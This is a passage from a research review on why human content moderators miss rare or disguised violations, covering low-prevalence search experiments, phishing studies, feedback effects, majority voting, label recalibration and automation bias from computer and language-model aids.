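Not every experiment has found that people miss rare targets more often. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013) had experts and novices look for three kinds of lesion that differed in frequency, and neither group missed more of the rare ones. The researchers thought the task might have been too easy, since people made few errors overall. By contrast, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets at prevalences of 10% and below, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

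The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, published in July 2026, pooled Nakashima's study with others. It found an average shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) and a small difference in sensitivity of 0.13 (interval from slightly below zero to 0.37). The standard deviations describe how much people differ from one another, so the shift cannot be converted directly into a miss rate.

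Results also vary widely between experiments. Caruso and colleagues estimated that a new study of this kind could find a shift in criterion anywhere from 0.10, which is hardly noticeable, to 3.50. For sensitivity, the range ran from a moderate loss at low prevalence to a moderate gain. A platform could therefore expect its reviewers to become more reluctant to call something a violation as violations become rarer, but it could not predict the size of the change from the published average.

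The researchers looked for features of the experiments that might explain the differences and identified feedback after every trial as one. The size of its effect is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.86 standard deviations. Summaries after a block of trials made no clear difference, but all six estimates came from one publication. Some newer experiments also suggest that immediate feedback matters. When researchers withheld it, low prevalence no longer made people stricter about what they reported as cancerous blood cells or road hazards.

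Moderators get little feedback, but this may not protect them from missing rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers got no feedback, and those without a correction key still missed 31% of rare targets. They knew how rare the targets were from the instructions and a notice on the screen, so feedback may be only one way of learning that there is usually nothing to find. Reviewers can also learn this from colleagues, from their own record of decisions, and from prevalence figures their employer may publish.

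Expertise made no significant difference to the shift in criterion, and the radiologists and security officers in these studies adapted to rarity much as novices did. Time limits also made no significant difference, whether people had less than 6 seconds, 8 to 12 seconds or as long as they liked. This is weak evidence that deadlines are harmless because, as Caruso and colleagues point out, experiments with strict deadlines tend to use smaller and simpler displays, which could hide the harm that hurrying does. The kind of image made no detectable difference either, although an earlier meta-analysis of 37 effects had found a weaker shift for simulated baggage and a stronger one for simple shapes.

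The shift in criterion grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each extra percentage point of difference in prevalence between the two conditions, and the relation looked roughly like a straight line. A straight line and the logarithmic curve from the phone game give very different forecasts for the prevalences that moderators face. Going from 2% to 0.01% is a change of only two percentage points, so the straight line adds about 0.1 to the shift. On a logarithmic scale, it is a 200-fold drop, which is larger than the drop from 50% to 2%. Signal detection theory supports the logarithm, because the ideal cut-off depends on the logarithm of the odds that an item is harmless. Most of the pooled experiments used prevalences between 2% and 5%, a range too narrow to tell the two curves apart.

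### From volunteers to reviewers

Most people in these experiments were untrained and had little at stake. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers were 21 years old on average and took part for 15 dollars or course credit. The researchers told them to treat the tools as dangerous items at an airport, but missing one harmed nobody. A reviewer who knows that a missed threat could lead to a death has a reason to accept more false alarms, and experiments with students cannot measure how much this affects reviewers in practice. Moderators may also face pressures that students do not, such as a daily quota or a penalty for removing harmless posts.

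The sessions were also short. Eighty minutes, with a suggested break after every 200 displays, is too little time to show the effects of fatigue or mind wandering over a shift, or how people adapt over months. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers switched between 50% and 2% prevalence within a single sitting, and the order made no systematic difference. A moderator may go for weeks without seeing a particular kind of violation, and such short experiments cannot show whether the criterion then becomes still stricter or settles at some level.

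Laboratory targets are also unambiguous and undisguised. Because the targets are unambiguous, the experiments measure oversights rather than disagreements about a rule, which prevalence might affect differently. In Fleck and Mitroff's displays, the computer placed the tool at random among the other objects, whereas a user trying to evade a filter chooses the wording or position of harmful material so that it will pass, and may have already tried several versions. The experiments are therefore more likely to underestimate than overestimate miss rates for disguised content.

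## Experiments with emails, labels and judgments

Finding a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase depends largely on looking in the right place, whereas a content reviewer often has the whole item in view and must read and judge it. Fewer experiments have tested this kind of task than searching images, and their results are less consistent. In some, people miss more harmful items when such items are rare. In others, people begin to see harm in things they had previously accepted.

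### Phishing emails

Phishing emails pose as messages from a trusted sender to steal passwords or plant malicious software. Like disguised posts, they are meant to get past both a filter and a reader. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) simulated an office job in *Hacking The Human*, in which people handled emails containing sensitive personal information. Each person dealt with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of emails, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, as it did in the airport phone game.

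According to the security company Kaspersky, the sample was only 33 people, all of them students. Each person in the 1% group received three attacks, so if the three groups were equal in size, that group's result rests on about 33 attacks. That may be enough to reveal a large effect, but it is weak evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

Sawyer and Hancock called the consequence a "prevalence paradox". As a filter improves, fewer attacks reach the person behind it, and they become more likely to miss those that do. A better filter would normally still reduce the total harm. In the 2005 experiment with pictures of tools, people missed 16% of targets at a prevalence of 10% and 30% at 1%. If emails worked the same way, a filter that removed about 90 of 100 attacks would cut the number that succeed from 16 to about 3. A forecast that assumed people would still miss 16% would put the number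 below 2. Such forecasts overstate what the person adds by more as the filter improves.

The paradox applies to people who handle what a filter lets through, such as office workers reading their email. It applies less to people who review flagged items, because the filter has made harmful items more common in their queue.

Sawyer and Hancock also considered how someone could create these conditions on purpose to attack the human operator instead of the software. An attacker might easily do this to a moderation team by flooding the queue with harmless posts that trigger the filter, which would make real violations a smaller share of what reviewers see.

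Other experiments with email have given less clear results. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, ran three experiments in which people classified emails as legitimate or not. In one, a low prevalence of phishing reduced people's sensitivity, whereas in visual search low prevalence mainly changes the criterion. In another, a heavy email load lowered accuracy when half the emails were phishing.

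More worryingly, people detected phishing at close to chance level in all three experiments. They were also overconfident, found the task easy and saw little threat in the emails. If reviewers can barely tell well-disguised harmful content from harmless content, making the harmful content more common in their queue will not help them much, and they may not realise how badly they are doing.

In the master's thesis *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (2023), Sherry Wei tried to reproduce the low-prevalence effect with real emails and a larger set of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the group. Sensitivity, criterion and miss rate did not differ significantly between the groups. Wei did not account for how well participants knew English, which could have obscured a difference, and miss rates are hard to estimate when each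 person sees very few phishing emails. Even so, the evidence that rarity makes people miss targets is considerably weaker for harmful messages than for pictures and baggage.

### When rarity widens the category

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people can become readier to call something a target when targets are rare. In one of their seven studies, which resembles a moderator's work, 84 students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals for experiments on people. The proposals averaged about 25 words, and several hundred other people had already rated how acceptable they were. One ambiguous proposal was to give volunteers a plant that would make them itch, while telling them it was a remedy for itching.

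The share of unethical proposals stayed at a third for half the students and fell in steps to about 4% for the others. Nobody told the students whether their decisions were right. By the end, the students who saw fewer and fewer unethical proposals were rejecting ambiguous ones more often than at the start, while the other group's standard had hardly changed.

The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether computer-generated faces were threatening. As threatening faces fell from 50% to 6% of the total, the students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier considered harmless. It also happened with dots that ranged from purple to blue. The researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent and offered them money for consistency, but none of these measures eliminated the effect. They tried these measures only with dots, so instructions or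 pay might work better when people judge texts.

In signal detection terms, these people lowered their criterion. Moderators who did the same would miss fewer borderline violations but raise more false alarms, and they might remove a post in June that they would have allowed in January. If the people who label a platform's random samples also widen their definition of harassment as harassment becomes rarer, measured prevalence will fall by less than actual prevalence. Levari and colleagues similarly conclude that staff at institutions that try to reduce social problems may fail to notice that they are succeeding.

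A written policy with examples probably limits this drift, because moderators can look up a rule, whereas the students had only their own sense of what was ethical. But policies still leave a good deal to judgment, particularly for threats and harassment, and the students changed their answers on ambiguous cases.

### Feedback and knowledge of how rare the targets are

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) showed in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* that the same people's judgments can shift in either direction, depending on whether they are told the right answers. They recruited 60 people online to judge whether dots were blue and analysed the answers of 51. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and 600 without. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the colour range, and then the share dropped to 10%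 without warning.

After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback, even among the bluest dots, and more when they got none. Sensitivity stayed largely the same either way. A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback condition first did not widen the category afterwards. They seemed to keep the strict criterion they had just learned.

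Lyu and colleagues explain the difference by what people can observe about their own performance. When half the items are targets, someone who misses 16% of targets and wrongly flags 16% of other items makes equal numbers of misses and false alarms. When 10% are targets, nine in ten of that person's errors are false alarms. People who get feedback can easily see this, and the natural response is to say "yes" less often. People without feedback notice only that they are saying "no" more and more. They can't tell whether targets have become rarer or they have become too demanding, and if they suspect the second, they compensate by saying "yes" more often. This explanation fits Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback makes the criterion shift further in visual search.

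Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, tested the same idea with people who searched for a letter T among Ls. Targets appeared in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare. Among the 98 who got no feedback, rarity did not reliably change the miss rate, but it increased false alarms.

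Professional experience reduces the effect of feedback but doesn't remove it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) showed images of white blood cells to 25 novices and 21 medical professionals. Participants had to pick out blasts, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia, as the share of blasts fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups began to demand more evidence before calling a cell a blast, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group changed significantly.

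The professionals who began without feedback already had a strict criterion for calling an image a blast when half the images were blasts. The researchers suggest that these people had learned at work to expect few blasts. Their review of earlier studies supports this explanation, because people who know that targets are rare show the low-prevalence effect even without feedback. The opposite effect, in which people widen the category, appears most reliably when they have no feedback, do not know the prevalence and have no clear standard for the category.

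Moderators may not widen their categories even though they lack feedback, because many of them know that violations are rare, and they may have learned the job from examples with marked answers. Habits formed with feedback can persist after it stops. Novices who had worked with feedback when blasts were rare kept their demanding criterion through the next 120 images, although half of those were blasts and feedback had stopped. *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large online study with images of skin lesions, found a similar carry-over.

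These results suggest that moderators' errors will depend on the rule they are applying. They will probably miss more violations when the rule is clear and they know that violations are rare. If the rule is vague and violations become rarer without anyone telling them, they may start to remove material they used to allow. A moderator could make both kinds of error in the same shift, and applying a wider definition of harassment would not help them recognise a threat disguised as a joke.

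The feedback that moderators do get may also be lopsided. Users can appeal when a platform removes their posts, but they have no reason to complain when it leaves their violations up. Moderators who hear mostly about wrongful removals would tend to demand more evidence before removing anything, and so would miss more violations.

### Majority votes and recalibrated labels

Organisations that need reliable labels often ask several people to label each item and take the majority answer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined whether this corrects people's tendency to miss rare items in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They began with data from two earlier experiments in which 96 students classified 300 images of white blood cells as blasts or normal cells. The students knew the share of blasts in each block of images and got no feedback in the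 main part of the experiments. When blasts made up 10% of a block, individual students missed 51.1% of them on average.

The researchers then randomly drew seven students' answers to each image, took the majority and repeated this 100 times. At most prevalences, the majority made fewer errors than individuals did. At 10% prevalence, it missed more blasts than individuals did, and the miss rate rose as the researchers increased the number of votes from one to three, five and seven.

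A short calculation shows why. If each of three people independently has a probability p of recognising a blast, the majority recognises it with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. For students who missed 51.1%, p is 0.489 and the formula gives 0.484, so the majority misses 51.6%, slightly more than one person does. With seven votes, the majority misses about 52.4%. A majority helps only when each voter is more likely than not to be right. If each person had missed 30%, three votes would have reduced the misses to 21.6%.

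The calculation treats all blasts as equally hard to recognise. In moderation, a team that misses only 30% of violations overall may still include few people who recognise a new coded phrase. If 80% of reviewers miss a post that uses one, a majority of three will miss it about 90% of the time. Majority voting is therefore likely to do worst with well-disguised content. Acting on any single vote would catch more of it but would also produce more false alarms.

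Epping and colleagues next ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the researchers are affiliated with Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. The 290 annotators each classified at least 200 images of blood cells. They received no feedback on about two-thirds of the images, and 20% of those were blasts. The rest were test images with known answers, which the app used to give feedback and rank the annotators.

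Blasts made up either 20% or 50% of the test images, and annotators either gave yes-or-no answers or used a slider to show how likely a blast was. Increasing the share to 50% made annotators miss fewer of the blasts among the other images but raise more false alarms. It also increased the share of blasts among all the images they saw from 20% to 30%, so the improvement may not be due to feedback alone.

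Stated probabilities helped once the researchers combined answers from several people. Someone who thinks a blast is 45% likely gives the same yes-or-no answer as someone who is sure there is none, while an average of probabilities keeps the difference. When 20% of the test images were blasts, averages of nine people's probabilities missed far fewer blasts than averages of nine yes-or-no answers.

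The probabilities were still too low. In one set of labels, among images that the crowd had rated as roughly 29% to 43% likely to be blasts, about three-quarters really were. Epping and colleagues corrected this with a formula that turns a stated probability p into a new one, f:

ln[f / (1 − f)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The ratio p / (1 − p) is the odds. Raising β raises every estimate, and α controls how spread out the estimates are. With α equal to 1, for example, a β of 1.1 triples the odds and turns an estimate of 36% into about 63%. The researchers chose α and β to fit the answers to the test images and then applied the formula to the other images. They did this for each person separately, and again for the averages of nine people's corrected answers.

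The results in the condition where 20% of the test images were blasts were approximately as follows:

| Source of the label | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One person, yes/no or probability | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One person, after individual recalibration | 60% | 3% |
| Nine people, yes/no | 28% | below 3% |
| Nine people, after individual recalibration only | 55% | below 3% |
| Nine people, after individual and crowd recalibration | 9% | 3% |

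Correcting each person's answers separately made the results worse. Epping and colleagues point out that each person had seen few test images, which makes the correction unstable, and that it can overcorrect when targets are rare. Another possible reason is that answers count as "blast" only above 50%. With that cutoff, an annotator with perfectly calibrated probabilities is like the ideal observer with equal payoffs and could miss most of the blasts.

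Correcting the averages worked because several people's weak suspicions can add up to strong evidence. When blasts are rare enough that most images should get an estimate far below 35%, nine people each giving an image 35% should raise the combined estimate well above that, but averaging leaves it at 35%. The crowd-level correction moved many such images above 50% and added few false alarms.

The errors carried over to image classifiers trained on the crowd's yes-or-no labels. These classifiers missed 24% of blasts in new images, while the labels themselves had missed 28%. Classifiers trained on the labels with both corrections had the lowest miss rate when 20% of the test images were blasts.

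A platform would find this correction harder to make because it needs test items with known answers that resemble the items under review. Epping and colleagues had 116 blasts in a test set of 580 images. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a test set with 116 violations would need 116,000 items, unless the platform added extra violations and adjusted for them. The test set would also contain only the kinds of violation the platform already knew about, so a correction that fits ordinary abuse might not suit new forms of evasion. The researchers caution that the biases may differ in content moderation and in tasks with more than two possible labels.

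### Repeated false headlines

Seeing the same claims repeatedly can also shift moderators' judgment. People tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested this with employees of TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators to technology firms. Most of the moderators worked in India and the Philippines.

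In the first experiment, 199 moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about COVID-19 were. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones. Half of the headlines were false. The moderators rated 45.3% of the new headlines as true and 48.5% of the repeated ones, a relative increase of 7.1%. The increase was similar for true and false headlines. The increase is small, but it followed only one earlier exposure, and moderators may see a popular falsehood many times.

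In a second experiment, with 239 moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy instead of interest when they first saw them. For this group, repetition no longer made false headlines more believable. General warnings seem less useful. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026) found no significant difference between studies that warned people that some statements might be false and studies that did not.

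How much the effect matters for moderators probably depends on what they are checking for when they first see a claim. Reviewing posts for misinformation already requires them to think about accuracy. But a moderator who first sees a false claim while checking for nudity or hate speech doesn't have to consider whether it is true, and may find it slightly more plausible if it later turns up in a misinformation queue.

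## Experiments in which reviewers see an automated verdict

In the experiments described so far, people judged items without knowing how a machine had classified them. Content reviewers usually know the filter's verdict, because posts reach the flagged queue when a filter scores them as suspicious, and reviewers who label a sample of passed posts know that the filter let them all through. The tendency to follow such verdicts instead of checking for oneself is called automation bias. According to the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it in medicine.

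Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People can act on a wrong flag, for instance by removing a harmless post because the filter marked it. They can also miss something because the filter did not flag it, which psychologists call an error of omission. Omissions matter more for filter evasion, because content that gets past a filter carries no flag.

### How much a missing flag should reassure

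Some reliance on a filter is rational. By the usual rule for updating probabilities, the odds that an unflagged item is harmful are

odds before filtering × miss rate / (1 − false-alarm rate)

In the earlier example of a million items, the filter missed 5% of harmful items and flagged 1% of harmless ones, so an item's odds of being harmful fall about twentyfold if it isn't flagged. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2, whose own evidence is independent of the filter's, would then raise its criterion for calling an item harmful by a further 1.5 standard deviations.

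However, a missing flag should hardly change reviewers' criterion for content that users have shaped to pass the filter. If the filter misses 90% of coded threats, the absence of a flag lowers the odds of such a threat by only about 9%. But reviewers can't apply a separate criterion to coded threats until they recognise them. They therefore extend the trust they learned from ordinary content to the content on which the filter is weakest.

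### Cancers that a computer aid left unmarked

Computer-aided detection software marks places on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, that may show signs of cancer. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, examined what happens when the software fails. They gave 20 professional readers 60 cases, half of them cancers, and asked which women should return for further tests. They had picked the cases so that the software marked only 10 of the 30 cancers correctly. It marked the wrong places on 11 and nothing at all on nine. Another 19 readers then judged the same cases without the software. The share of correct decisions was:

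| Type of case | Readers with the aid | Readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, marked | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the aid recognised fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the images. When those are excluded, aided readers recognised 33% of the unmarked cancers and unaided readers 54%, but that comparison includes only five cancers. The researchers also could not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the unaided group only after seeing the first group's results. Aided readers did somewhat worse even on correctly marked cancers. That difference was not statistically significant, but aided readers may have been more reluctant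 to recall anyone, which would account for part of the gap on unmarked cancers.

The aided readers had good reason to trust the software. All of them had used it in an earlier trial, where it left unmarked 23–41% of the normal cases in each set but only one or two of the 15 to 25 cancers, so an unmarked case was usually healthy. Some readers seem not to have noticed that the software now missed a larger share of the cancers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful than in the trial.

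Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing mark could mislead readers. They may search an unmarked image less thoroughly and never see the abnormality. Or they may see something ambiguous and take the missing mark as confirmation that it is harmless, using a tool meant for finding abnormalities to judge them. Readers with the aid also raised false alarms on 6% of unmarked normal cases, compared with 12% without it, so they were less willing to call an unmarked case suspicious. Either explanation could produce that pattern. A moderator would make the second mistake by noticing an odd phrase in a post but letting it go because the filter had passed it.

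### Wrong ratings and experienced readers

An aid that rates the whole image, instead of marking places on it, can mislead people more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image is. For each image, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

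Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists were correct 81.3% and 24.8% of the time, and very experienced ones 82.3% and 45.5%, so even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so they do not show how well the same radiologists would have rated the images unaided. Users would also probably come to distrust an AI that is wrong in 30% of cases.

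Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), an experiment with nine readers of brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they read without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI. An expert can check a wrong flag by looking at the marked spot, but has no particular spot to check when the AI misses an aneurysm.

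### Aids and rare targets

Half of the cases in Alberdi's experiment were cancers, so rarity had little effect on the results. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, trained students to recognise one type of cancer and had them search 1,000 mammograms in one sitting, 100 of which contained it. A simulated aid marked the cancer correctly on 60 of these 100, marked the wrong place on 20 and left 20 unmarked. It also marked a quarter of the normal images. The students missed the fewest cancers when the mark was correct and the most when there was no mark.

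That comparison alone does not prove that the aid did harm, since an unmarked cancer might be just as hard to find without the aid. Kunar had tested this in earlier work and found that people with an aid missed far more of the unmarked and wrongly marked cancers than people who searched without one. She also describes related experiments by Drew and colleagues, in which a wrong mark did more damage when targets were rare than when they were common.

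In four experiments with 152 students, reported in *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) used an aid that gave only a written verdict beside the image. Prevalence was again 10%, and the aid gave a message such as "Cancer Present" for 20 of 30 cancers and 90 of 270 normal images. Students still missed more cancers when the aid had not reported one. This suggests that the effect doesn't arise only because a box on the image draws the eye away from everything outside it.

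The students missed more cancers overall when every image carried a verdict than when the aid gave a message only for suspected cancers. The difference in miss rates between flagged and unflagged cancers was also larger. An explicit "Cancer Absent" therefore seems to reassure people more than no message does. This result is probably the one here most directly useful for content review. A low risk score or green tick beside every passed item gives the people who sample those items a reason to stop looking, and the team running the tool could easily hide it. Patterson and Kunar ran the four experiments on separate groups, all of which had an aid, so they could compare versions of the aid with each other but not with having no aid.

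### Explosives detection at airports

Airports use software that looks for explosives in X-ray images of cabin bags. The software can either mark a suspicious area and leave the screener to decide whether the alarm is real, or automatically send the bag for further inspection. Hättenschwiler and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, compared both arrangements with unaided screening. Screeners in their first year found substantially more explosives with the software's help. Screeners and software together detected the most explosives when the software sent bags for inspection automatically, but this also produced slightly more false alarms.

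A machine that decides alone does better because screeners who can overrule alarms dismiss some correct ones. In the example of a million items, reviewers likewise released 28.5 of the 95 harmful items the filter had caught. Automatic decisions are harder to justify on a platform than at an airport, because a false alarm on a platform removes something a person was entitled to post, while one at an airport leads to a bag search and a few minutes' delay.

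Screeners overrule correct alarms more often when they have seen many false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) gave 122 airport screeners a simulated task with aids of different reliability. The aids helped a lot when screeners performed poorly without them, but very little when screeners already performed well. When an aid raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags and only 30% of its alarms were correct, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets.

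A precision of 30% would be high for many flagged queues, and in the example of a million items it was below 1%. So reviewers could come to discount the filter's flags and still trust it when it flags nothing. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* contains evidence of this pattern. Radiologists allowed for an aid's false-alarm rate when it called a mammogram positive but not when it called one negative. That is roughly the right way to treat false alarms, since how much a missing flag should reassure a reviewer depends far more on the aid's miss rate. But reviewers see many of a filter's false alarms and almost none of its misses, so they can easily learn how far to distrust a flag but have little chance to learn how far to distrust its absence.

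### Whether aids still raise total detection

Defenders of these aids can reply that an aid could be worth having overall if it helps reviewers with the many items it catches, even if it hurts them on the few it misses. In some experiments, radiologists do find more cancers with an aid. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists looked at mammograms that included 31 cancers missed in the original screening. They identified 32.2% of these cancers without an aid and 42.1% with one, and 17 of the 19 radiologists improved.

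The radiologists also recalled more healthy women with the aid, 23.9% compared with 16.9% without it. By the signal detection formulas, d′ was 0.50 without the aid and 0.51 with it, so the radiologists had become more willing to recall women but hardly any better at telling who had cancer. They might have found as many cancers without the aid if someone had told them to recall more women.

Better evidence that aids help comes from reviewers who change their answers after seeing the software's. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, doctors read chest X-rays and then saw the software's marks. They accepted the mark for 78 of 117 abnormalities that they had at first missed. However, the software detected 93% of distinct abnormalities but only 50% of obscure ones, and doctors were also less likely to accept its marks on obscure ones.

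An automated aid can help some reviewers and hinder others even when it has no significant effect on average. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the trial in which Alberdi's readers had first used the software. Fifty readers had each judged 180 cases with and without the aid, and the original analysis found no significant average effect. The new analysis separated cases by difficulty and readers by skill. With the aid, the 44 less skilled readers' recognition rate for the 45 easier cancers was 1.6 percentage points higher, while the six most skilled readers' rate for the 15 difficult cancers was 14.5 points lower.

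The researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and the loss amounts to about 13 decisions by six people, so the exact figures are uncertain. They still suggest that experts are not always safer, although the experiments with wrong ratings had implied that they are. Skilled readers can recognise cancers that the software misses, so trusting it can worsen their results more than those of less skilled readers. The software had marked 82% of the easier cancers correctly but only 27% of the difficult ones.

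Another reader experiment, which the medical news site Patient Care reported, separated cancers directly by whether the software had marked them. Radiologists found 82.7% of marked cancers without the aid and 83.1% with it. They found 37.4% of unmarked ones without it and 30.1% with it. If m is the share of cancers that the software marks, the change in total detection in percentage points is

0.4m − 7.3(1 − m)

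This is positive only when m is above about 95%. The figure would differ for other aids and readers, and the small gain on marked cancers could easily be due to chance, but the same kind of calculation applies to any filter that shows reviewers its verdicts. Showing the verdicts may raise the total caught while the filter catches nearly everything, then lower it as more users learn to evade the filter. In practice, the older cancer aids seem to have made little net difference at best. Yee (2011), in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows*, reported on an analysis of 1.6 million mammograms in which detection was similar with and without the aids, but false alarms were more common with them.

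### Advice from language models

Language models can give reviewers reasons as well as verdicts. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes an early trial at Google, which used a queue of user reports, about 90% of them mistaken. A language model picked out the words in each item that might break a rule, and the software highlighted them for reviewers who had volunteered for the feature. Over two weeks and more than 500 items, the reviewers' recall was 9 percentage points higher than in the previous two weeks, and their precision was 11 points higher. They spent no more time on each item than before.

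When precision and recall both rise, reviewers have become better at telling violations from other posts, which the radiologists with the older aid did not. Highlighting may work better than a verdict because it directs people to the relevant words and leaves the decision to them. However, the trial compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so changes in the reports or the reviewers could account for some of the gain. The researchers also did not separate out items on which the model highlighted the wrong words or nothing, and they acknowledged that such help could bias reviewers towards agreeing with the model.

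In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) measured how wrong advice affects people who judge posts. They asked 450 people in Germany, who were not chosen for moderation experience, to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed. Each feed had ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and participants had to choose which provision of German criminal law an illegal post broke. A third worked without AI, a third saw one suggested provision with a short justification, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. The AI's advice was right for one of the illegal posts and wrong for the other.

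| Form of advice | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a justification | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several options | 82.0% | 74.0% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy by about 41 percentage points when it came as a single suggestion and by 8 when it came as arguments, even though the researchers had written stronger arguments for the wrong provision than for its rivals. The most damaging errors were near misses, such as suggesting the law against incitement to crime for a post that broke the law against hate speech. People were much better at rejecting suggestions unrelated to the post. Skilled evasion is likely to produce near misses, because a disguised post resembles something permissible.

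Which form of advice is better depends on how often the model is right. By the figures in the table, the single suggestion gives more correct answers overall once the model is right more than about 86% of the time. This threshold is imprecise because the difference between the designs when the advice was right was not statistically significant. The single suggestion was also faster, with a median of 204 seconds per post when the advice was right, compared with 236 for the other design. A company that tested both designs with an accurate model and compared only average accuracy could well choose the single suggestion, even though reviewers do worse with it on the posts the model gets wrong.

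The experiment measured how people classify a post that breaks the law, which is a different task from noticing one. Participants with either kind of assistant nearly always had some advice to consider, so the figures are weak evidence of how people judge posts that a model doesn't flag. Trained moderators who know the rules might also resist wrong suggestions better, as very experienced radiologists did.

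### What weakens the bias

Judging an item before seeing the machine's verdict may protect reviewers from its errors. In one of Kunar's experiments, 20 students gave an answer, then saw the aid's marks and could change it. They missed 21% of cancers overall, compared with 29% when the marks appeared with the image, and raised no more false alarms. They improved on cancers where the aid had marked the wrong place. Answering first made no significant difference on unmarked cancers, and students who did so missed slightly more of the correctly marked ones (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because they stuck to their first answer.

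So judging first did not clearly reduce the omissions that matter most for evasion. One reason may be that people search less carefully when they expect a machine to check afterwards. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew an aid would follow covered less of the image on their first look than people who had no aid. The second look did not make up for this, as Kunar's students spent only about half a second on it, compared with a second and a quarter on the first.

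In another of Kunar's experiments, students who could choose whether to consult the aid did so on only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but raised false alarms on 17% of normal images instead of 30%.

Companies could also word automated verdicts less definitely. Patterson and Kunar found that students depended less on the aid when it labelled a cancer "likely" rather than "present". But they were also worse at telling cancers from normal images, and of the four versions, the one with the fewest misses gave a definite message only for suspected cancers and no message otherwise. Making people less dependent on an aid does not help much if they also disregard it when it is right.

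Warnings and explanations also have mixed results. Patterson and Kunar describe earlier work in which people relied less on an aid after being told it was fallible. But the 2026 review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even though they knew the system was unreliable. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes a study of more than 600 people, from which Kunar, Montana and Watson concluded that making an aid more transparent impaired people's decisions. In Sekwenz's experiment, a justification for a single suggestion left most people unable to reject the suggestion when it was wrong. Explanations seem to help when they include arguments against the machine's answer.

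A platform can avoid the problem by not showing the reviewer any verdict. Thomas and colleagues proposed having a reviewer and a language model judge each item separately, with additional reviewers settling any disagreement. In a simulation with 80,000 decisions on comments, the model disagreed with the original reviewers 7.4% of the time. The researchers examined 400 of these disagreements and, depending on the policy, sided with the model in 34–49% of them and with the reviewer in 43–52%. These shares are rough because the researchers were not trained in the policies. If they are about right, the method would correct many mistakes with a modest amount of extra reviewing, but it cannot catch a violation that both the reviewer and the model miss.

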